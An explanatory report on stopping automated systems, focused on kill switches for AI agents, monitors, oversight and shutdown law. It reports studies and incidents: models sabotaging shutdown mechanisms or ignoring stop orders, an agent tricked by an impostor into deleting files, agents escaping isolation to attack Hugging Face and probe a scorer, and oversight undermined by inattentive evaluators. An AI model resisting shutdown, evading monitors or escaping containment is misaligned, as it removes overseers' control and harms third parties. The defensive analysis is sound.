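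If each of a dozen witnesses independently had an even chance of pressing the button, the chance that nobody would press it would be 1 in 4,096, or 0.00024, the same as for the pair of channels above. One case that made the news can't give a failure rate, but the assumption of independence is probably wrong here too. Passers-by may take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and few may know that they are allowed to stop an escalator. Adding more passers-by doesn't remove these shared causes of failure.

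Two riders did pull at McCluskey, and Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so indifference is not the whole explanation. The riders seem not to have thought of using the button, which makes the transit authority's later campaign a reasonable response. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident on the same escalator, the person directly ahead of the trapped rider pressed the stop button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but the outcome may also have depended on a witness being one step away.

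### Why trained pilots don't stop

Airline pilots train for years, yet they rarely use one of their most important halts when it is required. Airlines require crews to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only around 3% of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

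Considered as a halting function, the go-around rule has a PFD of 0.97. But pilots may have good reason to ignore it so often. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the source of those figures, found that pilots consider the criteria unrealistic. Crews also reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, in one go-around in ten. At that rate, abandoning all 400 unstable approaches would produce about 40 such outcomes, compared with one today. People stop following a rule that triggers too readily, just as they stop trusting a sensor that keeps causing spurious trips.

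Blajev and Curtis nevertheless make a strong case that crews go around too seldom. Over 16 years, going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. Their claim that it could prevent 54% of all accidents is weaker, because it appears to apply the 83% to all approach and landing accidents (65% of the total), and not all of those are excursions. An unstable approach is also an incomplete trigger for going around, because just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing.

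The report's recommendations would also suit a hospital or control room. The criteria should make sense to the people who apply them. Managers, who had mostly ignored the problem, should set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Airlines that can install automatic alerts for unstable approaches should prioritise them, because they "could be the single most effective way" to improve the decision. This is the judgement of people who studied the psychology closely, but the report gives no trial comparing crews with and without the alerts.

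### Supervising an AI that is usually right

A person who supervises an AI has the pilot's problem and also tends to accept the system's recommendations even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Perez also describes the opposite error, in which people override a machine that is right. Attention fades too, as it can for clinicians who supervise automatic drug delivery. Perez reports that in experiments where AI models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded as much because the human evaluators grew trusting and inattentive as because the models were skilful.

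Perez cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that such policies legitimize these systems by relying on a check that people can't perform. That seems right for a person who has to watch a screen for hours to catch a rare error, but less convincing for someone who gets a clear alarm, has practised the response and has several minutes to act. A designer can move the task towards the second situation by using a simple sensor to detect problems and leaving the person to decide what to do.

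Another option is to make the system halt when the operator does nothing. Suppose an operator must press stop when an alarm sounds, but is distracted one time in ten. If the system instead halts after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels, it reaches the safe state even when the operator is distracted. This causes more spurious trips, and operators who cancel a false alarm every day may start to cancel without looking. Running occasional test alarms and checking whether the operator noticed them would measure that habit and discourage it.

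### Detectors that learn

Some dangers have no simple sensor, and detecting them may take another trained model. Examples are an AI agent drifting away from its task, or a person under a car in a camera image. The miss rate of such a detector can be measured. Perez cites a study in which a monitor caught 94.7% of an AI agent's violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. It would be a mistake to label that monitor SIL 1 just because its 5.3% miss rate falls within the numerical range for that level.

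The failure rate λ of a pressure sensor is estimated from many identical sensors in similar service, and next year's faults will probably resemble last year's. A learned detector's miss rate is measured on a particular set of test examples, and it can change when the hospital gets different patients, the camera gets wet, or the developer updates the AI that the detector monitors. The detector's errors also cluster, so if it misses one wheelchair of an unusual design, it may miss every wheelchair of that design. An attacker can search for such gaps and use an input that the detector misses, so the average miss rate hardly matters in an attack.

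One answer is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Supporters of this approach point out that failure rates never covered everything. IEC 61508 itself deals with design mistakes mainly by prescribing methods of work, since nobody can assign a failure rate to an engineer's misunderstanding. A safety case can include the detector without giving an exact failure rate for it. It might use the results of people paid to fool the detector as a pessimistic estimate, restrict the claim to the conditions they tested, and rely on a fixed limit to contain whatever the detector misses.

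For example, the writer might assume that the detector misses one danger in ten, even though it missed one in twenty in tests. If an independent pressure switch fails with probability 0.0044, the probability that both fail is 0.00044. As with the two channels, this calculation depends on independence, so it does not hold if the detector reads its data from the same pressure sensor as the switch. A cautious writer would give the detector no credit and ask whether the switch is good enough alone.

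A safety case can also look complete while being badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The best protection is probably a reviewer who has the time, data and authority to reject the safety case, and who starts by looking for the fault that would stop the halt from working.

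## Can an AI agent keep acting after it is told to stop?

An AI agent can keep acting after someone tells it to stop, and even if it halts, instructions it has already issued may keep running elsewhere. An agent's work passes through several programs, often at different companies, and switching off one does not switch off the rest.

A hospital might use an agent to keep a ward supplied with gloves. A language model receives the stock figures and produces text requesting 50 boxes. A conventional program, which Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls the harness, reads the request and sends an order from the hospital's account. The supplier's computer places the order in a queue, and a warehouse worker packs it the next morning. Meanwhile, the harness passes the confirmation back to the model, which produces its next request.

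As the first section explained, a halt can work through the conventional software regardless of what the model outputs. But according to Perez, that software includes several programs, among them the one that drives the model, the connectors to its tools and the services those connectors reach. Whoever orders the halt has to know about all of them.

### Five places to stop an agent

| Where staff intervene | What stops | What can keep running |
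|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions | Scheduled jobs, and any backup model the harness switches to |
| The harness | New actions by that copy of the agent | Other copies, helper agents it started, automatic restarts |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | Use of the accounts they open | Sessions already open, and keys nobody has listed |
| The network | All traffic from the agent's computers | Programs on those computers, and orders that other companies already hold |
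| The receiving system | Further actions on that system | The agent's work everywhere else |

A substitute model, recommended earlier in case a supplier withdraws the main one, can undo a halt. If staff cut off the main model because the agent is misbehaving, and the harness automatically switches to the substitute, the agent continues the same task with the same accounts. The harness needs separate settings for a supplier outage and a deliberate halt.

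An agent can also keep its access after staff cancel its password. Many services check a password once and then issue a temporary key, which works until it expires unless the service cancels it too. An agent that sends one request every ten seconds could make 360 more requests if the key has an hour left, or 30 if it has five minutes left.

Staff should usually cut the agent's access to its accounts and the network before they cut off the model, because a model without that access can only produce text. The exception is when the agent is partway through a pair of steps that belong together, such as taking stock off one hospital's record and adding it to another's. Cutting access after the first step leaves the stock on neither record. The harness should finish the pair first if that is quick and safe. Otherwise, it should list the pair for a person to repair. According to a survey that Perez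 cites, many deployed agents lack rollback, which automatically undoes unfinished work.

### When the orders have already gone out

Suppose a group of six hospitals uses an agent to order infusion fluid, book vans and move stock between sites. At 2 p.m. a software update changes one hospital's stock feed from bags to boxes of ten, so its 900 bags appear as 90. The agent begins to correct a shortage that doesn't exist. At 2:30 a pharmacist notices, and the duty manager cancels the agent's credentials. By then the agent has produced 40 instructions.

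| Where the instruction is at 2:30 | Number | Effect of cancelling the credentials | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted but not sent | 5 | Stops it | Check whether anyone needs it |
| In the hospitals' outgoing queue | 8 | None, and the queue sends it at 2:45 | Hold the queue |
| Accepted by a supplier | 15 | None | Cancel it and get confirmation |
| On a van | 9 | None | Phone the driver |
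| Delivered | 3 | None | Arrange a return |

The halt stopped 5 of the 40 instructions. Holding the queue before 2:45 would stop another 8, and people outside the agent's software have to deal with the other 27.

Recalling one van is urgent. It left Hospital B at 2:15 with 200 bags, on a 90-minute drive. At 2:30, Hospital B has 60 bags left and is using 15 an hour, so it will run out at 6:30. If somebody phones the driver now, the van will be back by 2:45. If nobody does, and staff at the destination realise only at 5:30 that they don't need the load, the van won't get back until 7:00.

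Cancelling all 15 accepted orders would also be a mistake. If four of them are for hospitals that really are short, cancelling them would create the shortage the agent was there to prevent. Someone who knows the wards has to sort the orders, starting with those that could harm a patient or become impossible to recall soonest.

That person needs a list of work in progress. Before sending each instruction, the harness should write an entry with the order number, recipient, purpose and latest time for cancelling. If it wrote the entry afterwards, a halt between the two steps would leave an order missing from the list. If an entry has no confirmation, the order may or may not have reached the supplier, so staff have to ask. Staff must also be able to open the list once the agent is off.

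A supplier may accept cancellations only from the account that placed the order, which is the account the duty manager has just closed. Staff therefore need their own way to cancel. They also need a fallback for that evening's ordering that doesn't rely on the stock feed that misled the agent, such as counting the bags on the shelves.

Restarting is also risky, because the harness may resend every order that lacks a confirmation. If each order keeps its original number, the supplier's computer can detect duplicates and ignore them.

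### Why a typed "stop" is not a kill switch

An AI agent can keep acting after it is told to stop because, unlike an emergency stop button on a press, a typed "stop" is text that the model has to process. The harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions, may not pass that text on until the current action finishes. The model then has to reply in a way that amounts to stopping, and the harness has to act on that reply.

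Theorists also expected that a capable agent might act to prevent a shutdown, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal, because an agent achieves more of almost any goal by continuing to run. Perez also cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system trained by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. A company that runs halting drills on a system that is still learning should check for both behaviors.

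In experiments, AI agents have kept acting after being told to stop. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. According to Perez, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 15.8% in scenarios where the motive was to resist shutdown, compared with 26% where the motive was to save effort. The study tested 21 agents in scenarios with no attacker, harmful request or broken software. In one, a rush of patients overwhelms a hospital, and the test is whether an agent that summarises patients' records uploads them to an outside service to save time.

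The 97% and 16% figures measure different things. The 97% is for the most resistant models in a test where finishing a task conflicted with allowing a shutdown. The 16% covers risky actions across many invented situations, which language models wrote and another language model judged, with some human checks. Models also often recognise that they are in a test, and nobody has figures from ordinary use. The experiments are a good reason not to rely on an agent's obedience, but a hospital can't use either number to estimate how often its own agent would ignore a halt command.

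In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested models in a setting closer to everyday work. They inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents doing programming tasks, then noted how each of seven current models responded. The request came in six wordings, from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator.

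Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the task set. At those rates, if a company told 200 such agents to stop, about two to seven would carry on. The single hardware channel in the previous section, tested once a year, failed in 0.44% of demands, and its failure rate does not depend on how someone words the request.

The wording of the stop request affected the models' behavior. One request warned that the agent had used 95% of its budget and ordered it to terminate at once, and one model responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of the failures.

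These were programming tasks, and for the benchmark sets the researchers recorded the models' replies without carrying out the commands. The rates could be higher or lower for an agent that books ambulances. The rates varied between models from zero to 11.7% on the same tasks, so a buyer needs the figure for the model it will use.

### Stop orders from impostors

An agent that obeys every stop order is also unsafe, because anyone who can send it a message can switch it off. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test on Discord, a messaging platform, in which someone changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. The impostor then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There the agent accepted the name and began to carry out privileged requests, including an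 order to shut down. Perez adds that the agent deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Biyani and colleagues tested for the same fault, without the signature check, by planting 32 stop orders in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the planted orders, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Qwen also failed to comply with nearly half of the genuine requests on similar tasks when it had no way to verify them. A model that can't tell who is giving an order has to risk either obeying planted orders or disregarding genuine ones.

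*Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so the agent can recognise the owner in any channel. That would have helped here, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. A signature check that the model may use or ignore has the same weakness. In the tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed the order was genuine.

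It would be better for the harness to check the signature and cut off the agent's access itself. Stopping the agent then doesn't depend on the model obeying the order, and text planted in a file has no effect because the harness accepts stop orders only through its own channel.

How strictly an agent should check who is ordering it to stop depends on what a false halt would do. Anyone on the ward could be allowed to stop an agent that drafts appointment letters, but if the agent schedules oxygen deliveries, a stranger could harm patients by halting it. A strict check can also delay the halt in a real emergency, especially if the person with the key can't be reached. One compromise is to let any member of staff block new actions for ten minutes, but require the duty manager's key to extend the halt or restart the agent.

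### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face arose from OpenAI's internal test of its models' skill at cyber-attacks, which it ran with reduced safeguards. Roughly 1,200 agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security Newswire. About 700 took part in the attack. Perez reports that independent investigators thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

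Hugging Face's security team and its own agents stopped the intrusion at the receiving end. OpenAI could have cut off the model, the harness and the network, but it took four days to connect the attack to them. During that time, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but couldn't reach its source.

If Hugging Face had known whom to call, the halt could have stopped the agents themselves as well as their access to one victim, which matters when an agent has several targets. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including this attack. The British minister quoted in the article expects a pending cyber-security bill to cover the reporting of AI incidents.

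The number of agents also affects how long a shutdown takes. At ten seconds per agent, an operator would need 200 minutes to stop 1,200 agents, and those still running could keep working together in the meantime. A group of agents needs a shared control, such as one network gateway that staff can close.

Perez treats the incident as evidence that agents outside a laboratory can defeat the mechanisms meant to hold or halt them. The agents did get round their isolation, but he doesn't mention them ignoring an order to stop, so his account provides little evidence of how often an agent would disobey one. These agents also specialised in attacks and had reduced safeguards, whereas a hospital's ordering agent would normally have fewer skills and stricter limits.

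### What the British cyber-security agency advises

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of this kind. It is working on formal guidance to replace the advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the agency's warning that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Organisations should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communications with the computers that run the model. These measures cover three of the five stopping points in the table above.

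Much of the remaining advice makes agents easier to halt. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, so that a hospital can close the agent's account without locking out a pharmacist. The agent should have only the credentials its task needs, and they should expire as soon as practical. A separate program called a proxy can add the credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. If every request has to pass through the proxy, shutting down the proxy cuts off the agent's access to all its accounts at once.

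The NCSC wants agents to run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which files, programs and networks they can reach. Network access should be off by default, with a list of permitted connections. The agency warns that an agent might find a weakness in its sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation. For the riskiest work, the strongest option is to run the model locally in a disconnected environment. An agent that orders supplies needs a network connection, so its operator has to rely on narrower permissions and closer monitoring.

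Written instructions can fail even when the model does not resist them. Software often compresses a long conversation to save space, and the NCSC warns that this may remove important limits. An order such as "do not contact this supplier again" could be lost this way. The agency recommends repeating critical instructions but says organisations should not rely on prompts alone.

The NCSC suggests that operators help outsiders trace an agent by using internet addresses that can be looked up and adding identifying details to outgoing messages. In a case like Hugging Face's, this might have replaced a four-day search with a phone call. But it works only if the traffic leaves by the labelled route, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox may use another. The operator therefore also needs an alarm on its own network for connections outside the permitted list. In a separate statement, the NCSC's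 chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough.

The agency suggests that organisations first run experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise, and allow overnight work only after the controls have proved effective. Turner's account includes no procedure for orders an agent has already sent, so a hospital or carrier would have to write its own.

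Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent has stopped. Staff order a halt, then confirm that the agent can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. The drill should include teams of agents, because testing one alone would not have revealed what the 1,200 agents could do together.

A useful test would give the agents a harmless task with a scheduled job, a queued message and an open session, and then halt them. Testers should check for activity at the receiving systems instead of asking the agents whether they have stopped. They should keep checking until the longest-lived key has expired and the last scheduled job should have run.

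### How far the three sectors use agents

It is unclear how many hospitals, carriers and utilities let agents place orders or change settings without approval. In an earlier post, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC described agents as just starting to appear in real organisations and advised using them only for low-risk tasks. According to CISA's guidance from late 2025, language models in critical infrastructure were mostly in business offices, away from the equipment. The supply example above is therefore a realistic near-term use, but these sources don't describe an agent with free control of a reactor or ventilator.

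Buyers may also struggle to learn how to stop the agents on sale. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents in which most developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about oversight or stopping the agents. A hospital should ask for that information before it signs a contract. The NCSC's earlier guidance tells organisations to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it and to start with small, tightly limited trials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

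Some jobs don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies from four other countries, recommends considering lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. The six hospitals could replace their agent with a rule that reorders fluid when stock falls below a set level. The faulty feed would have caused mistaken orders under that rule too, but the rule could have sent only one kind of order to a few known suppliers, and staff could have found and cancelled them all from a single list.

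## Who may order a halt, and what does the law require?

A pharmacist who stops a hospital's ordering agent gets her authority from her employer. Few AI laws let anyone outside the hospital order the same halt, or specify which hospital staff should have that power. The EU AI Act has two provisions on halting, which will apply from December 2027. American politicians proposed several shutdown powers in 2026.

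### Two provisions in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build each system so that its overseers can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. This requirement applies only as far as it is appropriate and proportionate. An insulin pump needs a carefully designed fallback, while a model that only displays a risk score may need no more than a way to hide the score.

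Article 26(5) applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. If a hospital, for example, has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use, and tell the supplier and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. A company that breaks this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

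Article 26(5) fits poorly with Article 14. It does not mention a safe state and makes no exception for a system whose sudden suspension would hurt people. An earlier section described an AI that holds back heaters in 500,000 homes. A utility that suspended it in one step would comply with Article 26(5) but might unbalance the grid. The sensible reading is that a deployer may suspend use through the safe procedure the maker built under Article 14, but deployers have to infer this themselves.

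### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for products covered by other EU safety laws.

| System | When the halting duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI that triages emergency patients or ranks emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in road traffic control or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
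| AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, such as an automated insulin pump | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars and trucks | Not directly; the EU has to write such duties into its vehicle rules |

Software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually needs outside approval in the EU, so a commercial sepsis model would normally belong in the third row. A system on sale before its date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so hospitals may run exempt models for years.

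The second row is also limited to AI used as a "safety component". The Act's recitals give water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI that only plans the cheapest way to run a grid may not qualify, although halting it carelessly could still cut off customers.

### What the Act leaves open

Perez argues that the Act does not settle who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. Suppose that the hospital from the earlier section, with 20 sepsis cases a month and a sensitivity floor of 0.65, has a month in which its model catches only 12 cases. A nurse wants the model turned off that night, the head of the AI committee attributes the result to chance, and the supplier insists that the model is working normally.

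The Act requires the hospital to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so somebody must have the power to act. But it doesn't settle whose opinion counts when those people disagree. The evidence threshold, "reason to consider" that a system "may" present a risk, is also vague and low. A healthy model would fall below the hospital's floor in about 3% of months. If that alone triggered the duty to suspend, the hospital would have to suspend a healthy model about once every three years.

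The rules for restarting are the least settled. If the model catches 17 of 20 cases in the next month's silent test, the hospital might restore the alerts itself or wait for the supplier or the authority to agree. Article 26(5) sets no criteria for resuming use, so a hospital has to write its own, ideally before the first suspension, when nobody is under pressure to get the tool back.

National authorities in the EU can order a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that deployers already have. Perez may therefore go too far in concluding that no public authority in the EU can invoke the stop in a running system, on the grounds that the authorities' powers concern a product's place on the market. But a recall follows an investigation, and the company may get up to 15 working days to comply, so it is no use in an emergency. The European Commission has a similar power over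 general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a hospital's agent.

### Korea, NIST and the American states

Korea has come closer to settling who may order a halt. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, anyone who receives an official request to activate an emergency shutdown must comply unless they have good cause. But Perez notes that the minister can only recommend that operators adopt such a shutdown. An operator could therefore receive a request to activate a shutdown it never built, and might cite that as good cause for not complying.

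The American federal text is voluntary, and no one enforces it. It is part of the AI risk framework published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, but gives no threshold for poor performance. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for doing so, which fills a gap in the EU text.

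Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also requires anyone whose AI controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a comparable standard. A utility there therefore has to consider how it would deactivate its AI. How quickly it must be able to do so depends on what counts as reasonable.

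Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it.

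The figure of seven of forty understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine more are technical standards or corporate frameworks, which companies mostly follow by choice. Without those, the count is seven of eighteen. The survey also excludes laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Much of the power to order a halt in healthcare, logistics and critical infrastructure comes from those laws. California's motor vehicle department used its permit rules to take Cruise's cars off the road, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The clearest gap is for general-purpose AI agents, which may work in a hospital, a warehouse and a utility without being a regulated product in any of them.

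### What stock markets learned

Stock markets have regulated automatic halts for longer, and an accident at the American broker Knight Capital shows why. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a disused program, and a setting that the new software reused for another purpose switched it back on. The program kept sending orders without registering that customers' requests had already been filled, so Knight made about four million trades from 212 requests.

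The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no adequate procedure for such an incident. Knight's staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those seven. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

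EU rules that have applied since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every exchange they use. They address several questions that the AI Act leaves open:

- Compliance staff must have access to the kill function, or be in contact at all times with somebody who does.
- The firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for it.
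- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
- An automatic limit disables a system that has repeated a strategy too many times, and a designated member of staff has to re-enable it.

Exchanges also have a kill function, which they can use when a firm cannot cancel its own orders or when a regulator suspends the firm. This gives a second organisation, with no stake in the firm's trades, the means to halt them.

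Cancelling orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, just as cancelling an agent's credentials does not recall a van it has already dispatched. Hospitals also can't copy the rule in full, because cancelling a medical order might injure someone, which cancelling a share order rarely does. Tracing each action to its source and naming the person who may restart the system would carry over well.

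### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez also examined 1,400 reports of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Companies, regulators, courts or service providers stopped it in most of the other 241 cases, and an automatic technical cutoff stopped it in only 32.

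The 80% figure is not a failure rate for kill switches, because many harms are over in a second. In one of the reports, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over. The figure may also miss successful halts, since a halt that works early enough may never lead to a report.

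Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had written beforehand. The models agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed the classification in five. The paper is a preprint, so independent reviewers may not yet have examined the method.

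His main conclusion is that the missing element is usually authority rather than technology. He judged that a stop was possible but absent in 632 of the 972 cases, and that the missing element was legal or institutional in 506 of those. This result depends partly on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. He also coded no case as impossible to stop even in principle, which suggests a generous idea of what is possible.

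The cases of physical harm are a smaller group, but they are more relevant to medicine, logistics and infrastructure, and they show the opposite pattern. The missing element was technical in 51 of these 64 cases. Fifteen of those involved vehicles, nine involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A new legal power would not have helped a car that failed to detect what was in front of it. The numbers are small and come from a catalogue that over-represents visible accidents, but they fit the Cruise collision, where the car's perception of the scene was wrong long before any regulator could act.

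### The shutdown powers proposed in 2026

Most American proposals of 2026 concern the companies that build the largest models. They would affect a hospital or carrier mainly by halting a model it depends on.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What would justify it | Latest step by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of several listed incidents has occurred | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
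| AI Emergency Button Act | The company itself | The company would decide | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate on 16 September |
| Frontier Act | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, later revised |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; it would produce guidelines on tracking and controlling agents | Not applicable | Announced on 9 September |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Released on 18 November |

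Support for such powers grew after the Hugging Face intrusion, but Congress has moved slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act had not formally introduced it a week after announcing it. According to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), it was unclear by 29 September whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election. On 19 November three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, points out that this phrase requires judgement and contains no measurable criterion.

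The British government rejected an amendment on shutting down AI in an emergency. Perez lists the United Kingdom among countries with no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Hardly any hospital or trucking firm would meet these conditions, though the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definitions every year.

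A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the model down entirely. If the secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the process would run as follows:

1. The secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then orders action in proportion to the incident.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, keeps the model and its operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
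3. Officials check this through an audit, operating data or an inspection.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile.
5. The secretary has five days to respond. Silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill has no provision on when the model may return, so an order could stay in force after the danger had passed, until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

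The triggers vary widely in seriousness. One is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", which could include a model that pursues an unintended goal and disobeys an operator's instruction in a setting related to critical infrastructure. Read broadly, that might cover a single agent at a water company that kept working after being told to stop. The proportionality requirement should prevent a nationwide shutdown over one such agent, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate.

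The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which its supporters cite. Incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents internally at the time. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's systems. The printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, which may explain why the wording doesn't clearly cover it. The date also weakens the criticism, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to the intrusion.

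### What California proposes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies made their recommendations two months later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

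According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate every shutdown afterwards. The proposal still needs a way to establish that the danger has passed, because a company that wants its model back and an official who fears blame will probably interpret the same evidence differently.

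To provide independent evidence, the state would license outside auditors to test models throughout development and use. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also need verified protocols for shutting their models down. According to CalMatters, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The recommendations suggest that officials could assign the auditors, which would remove part of that pressure.

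None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them from January.

### Should a government have this power?

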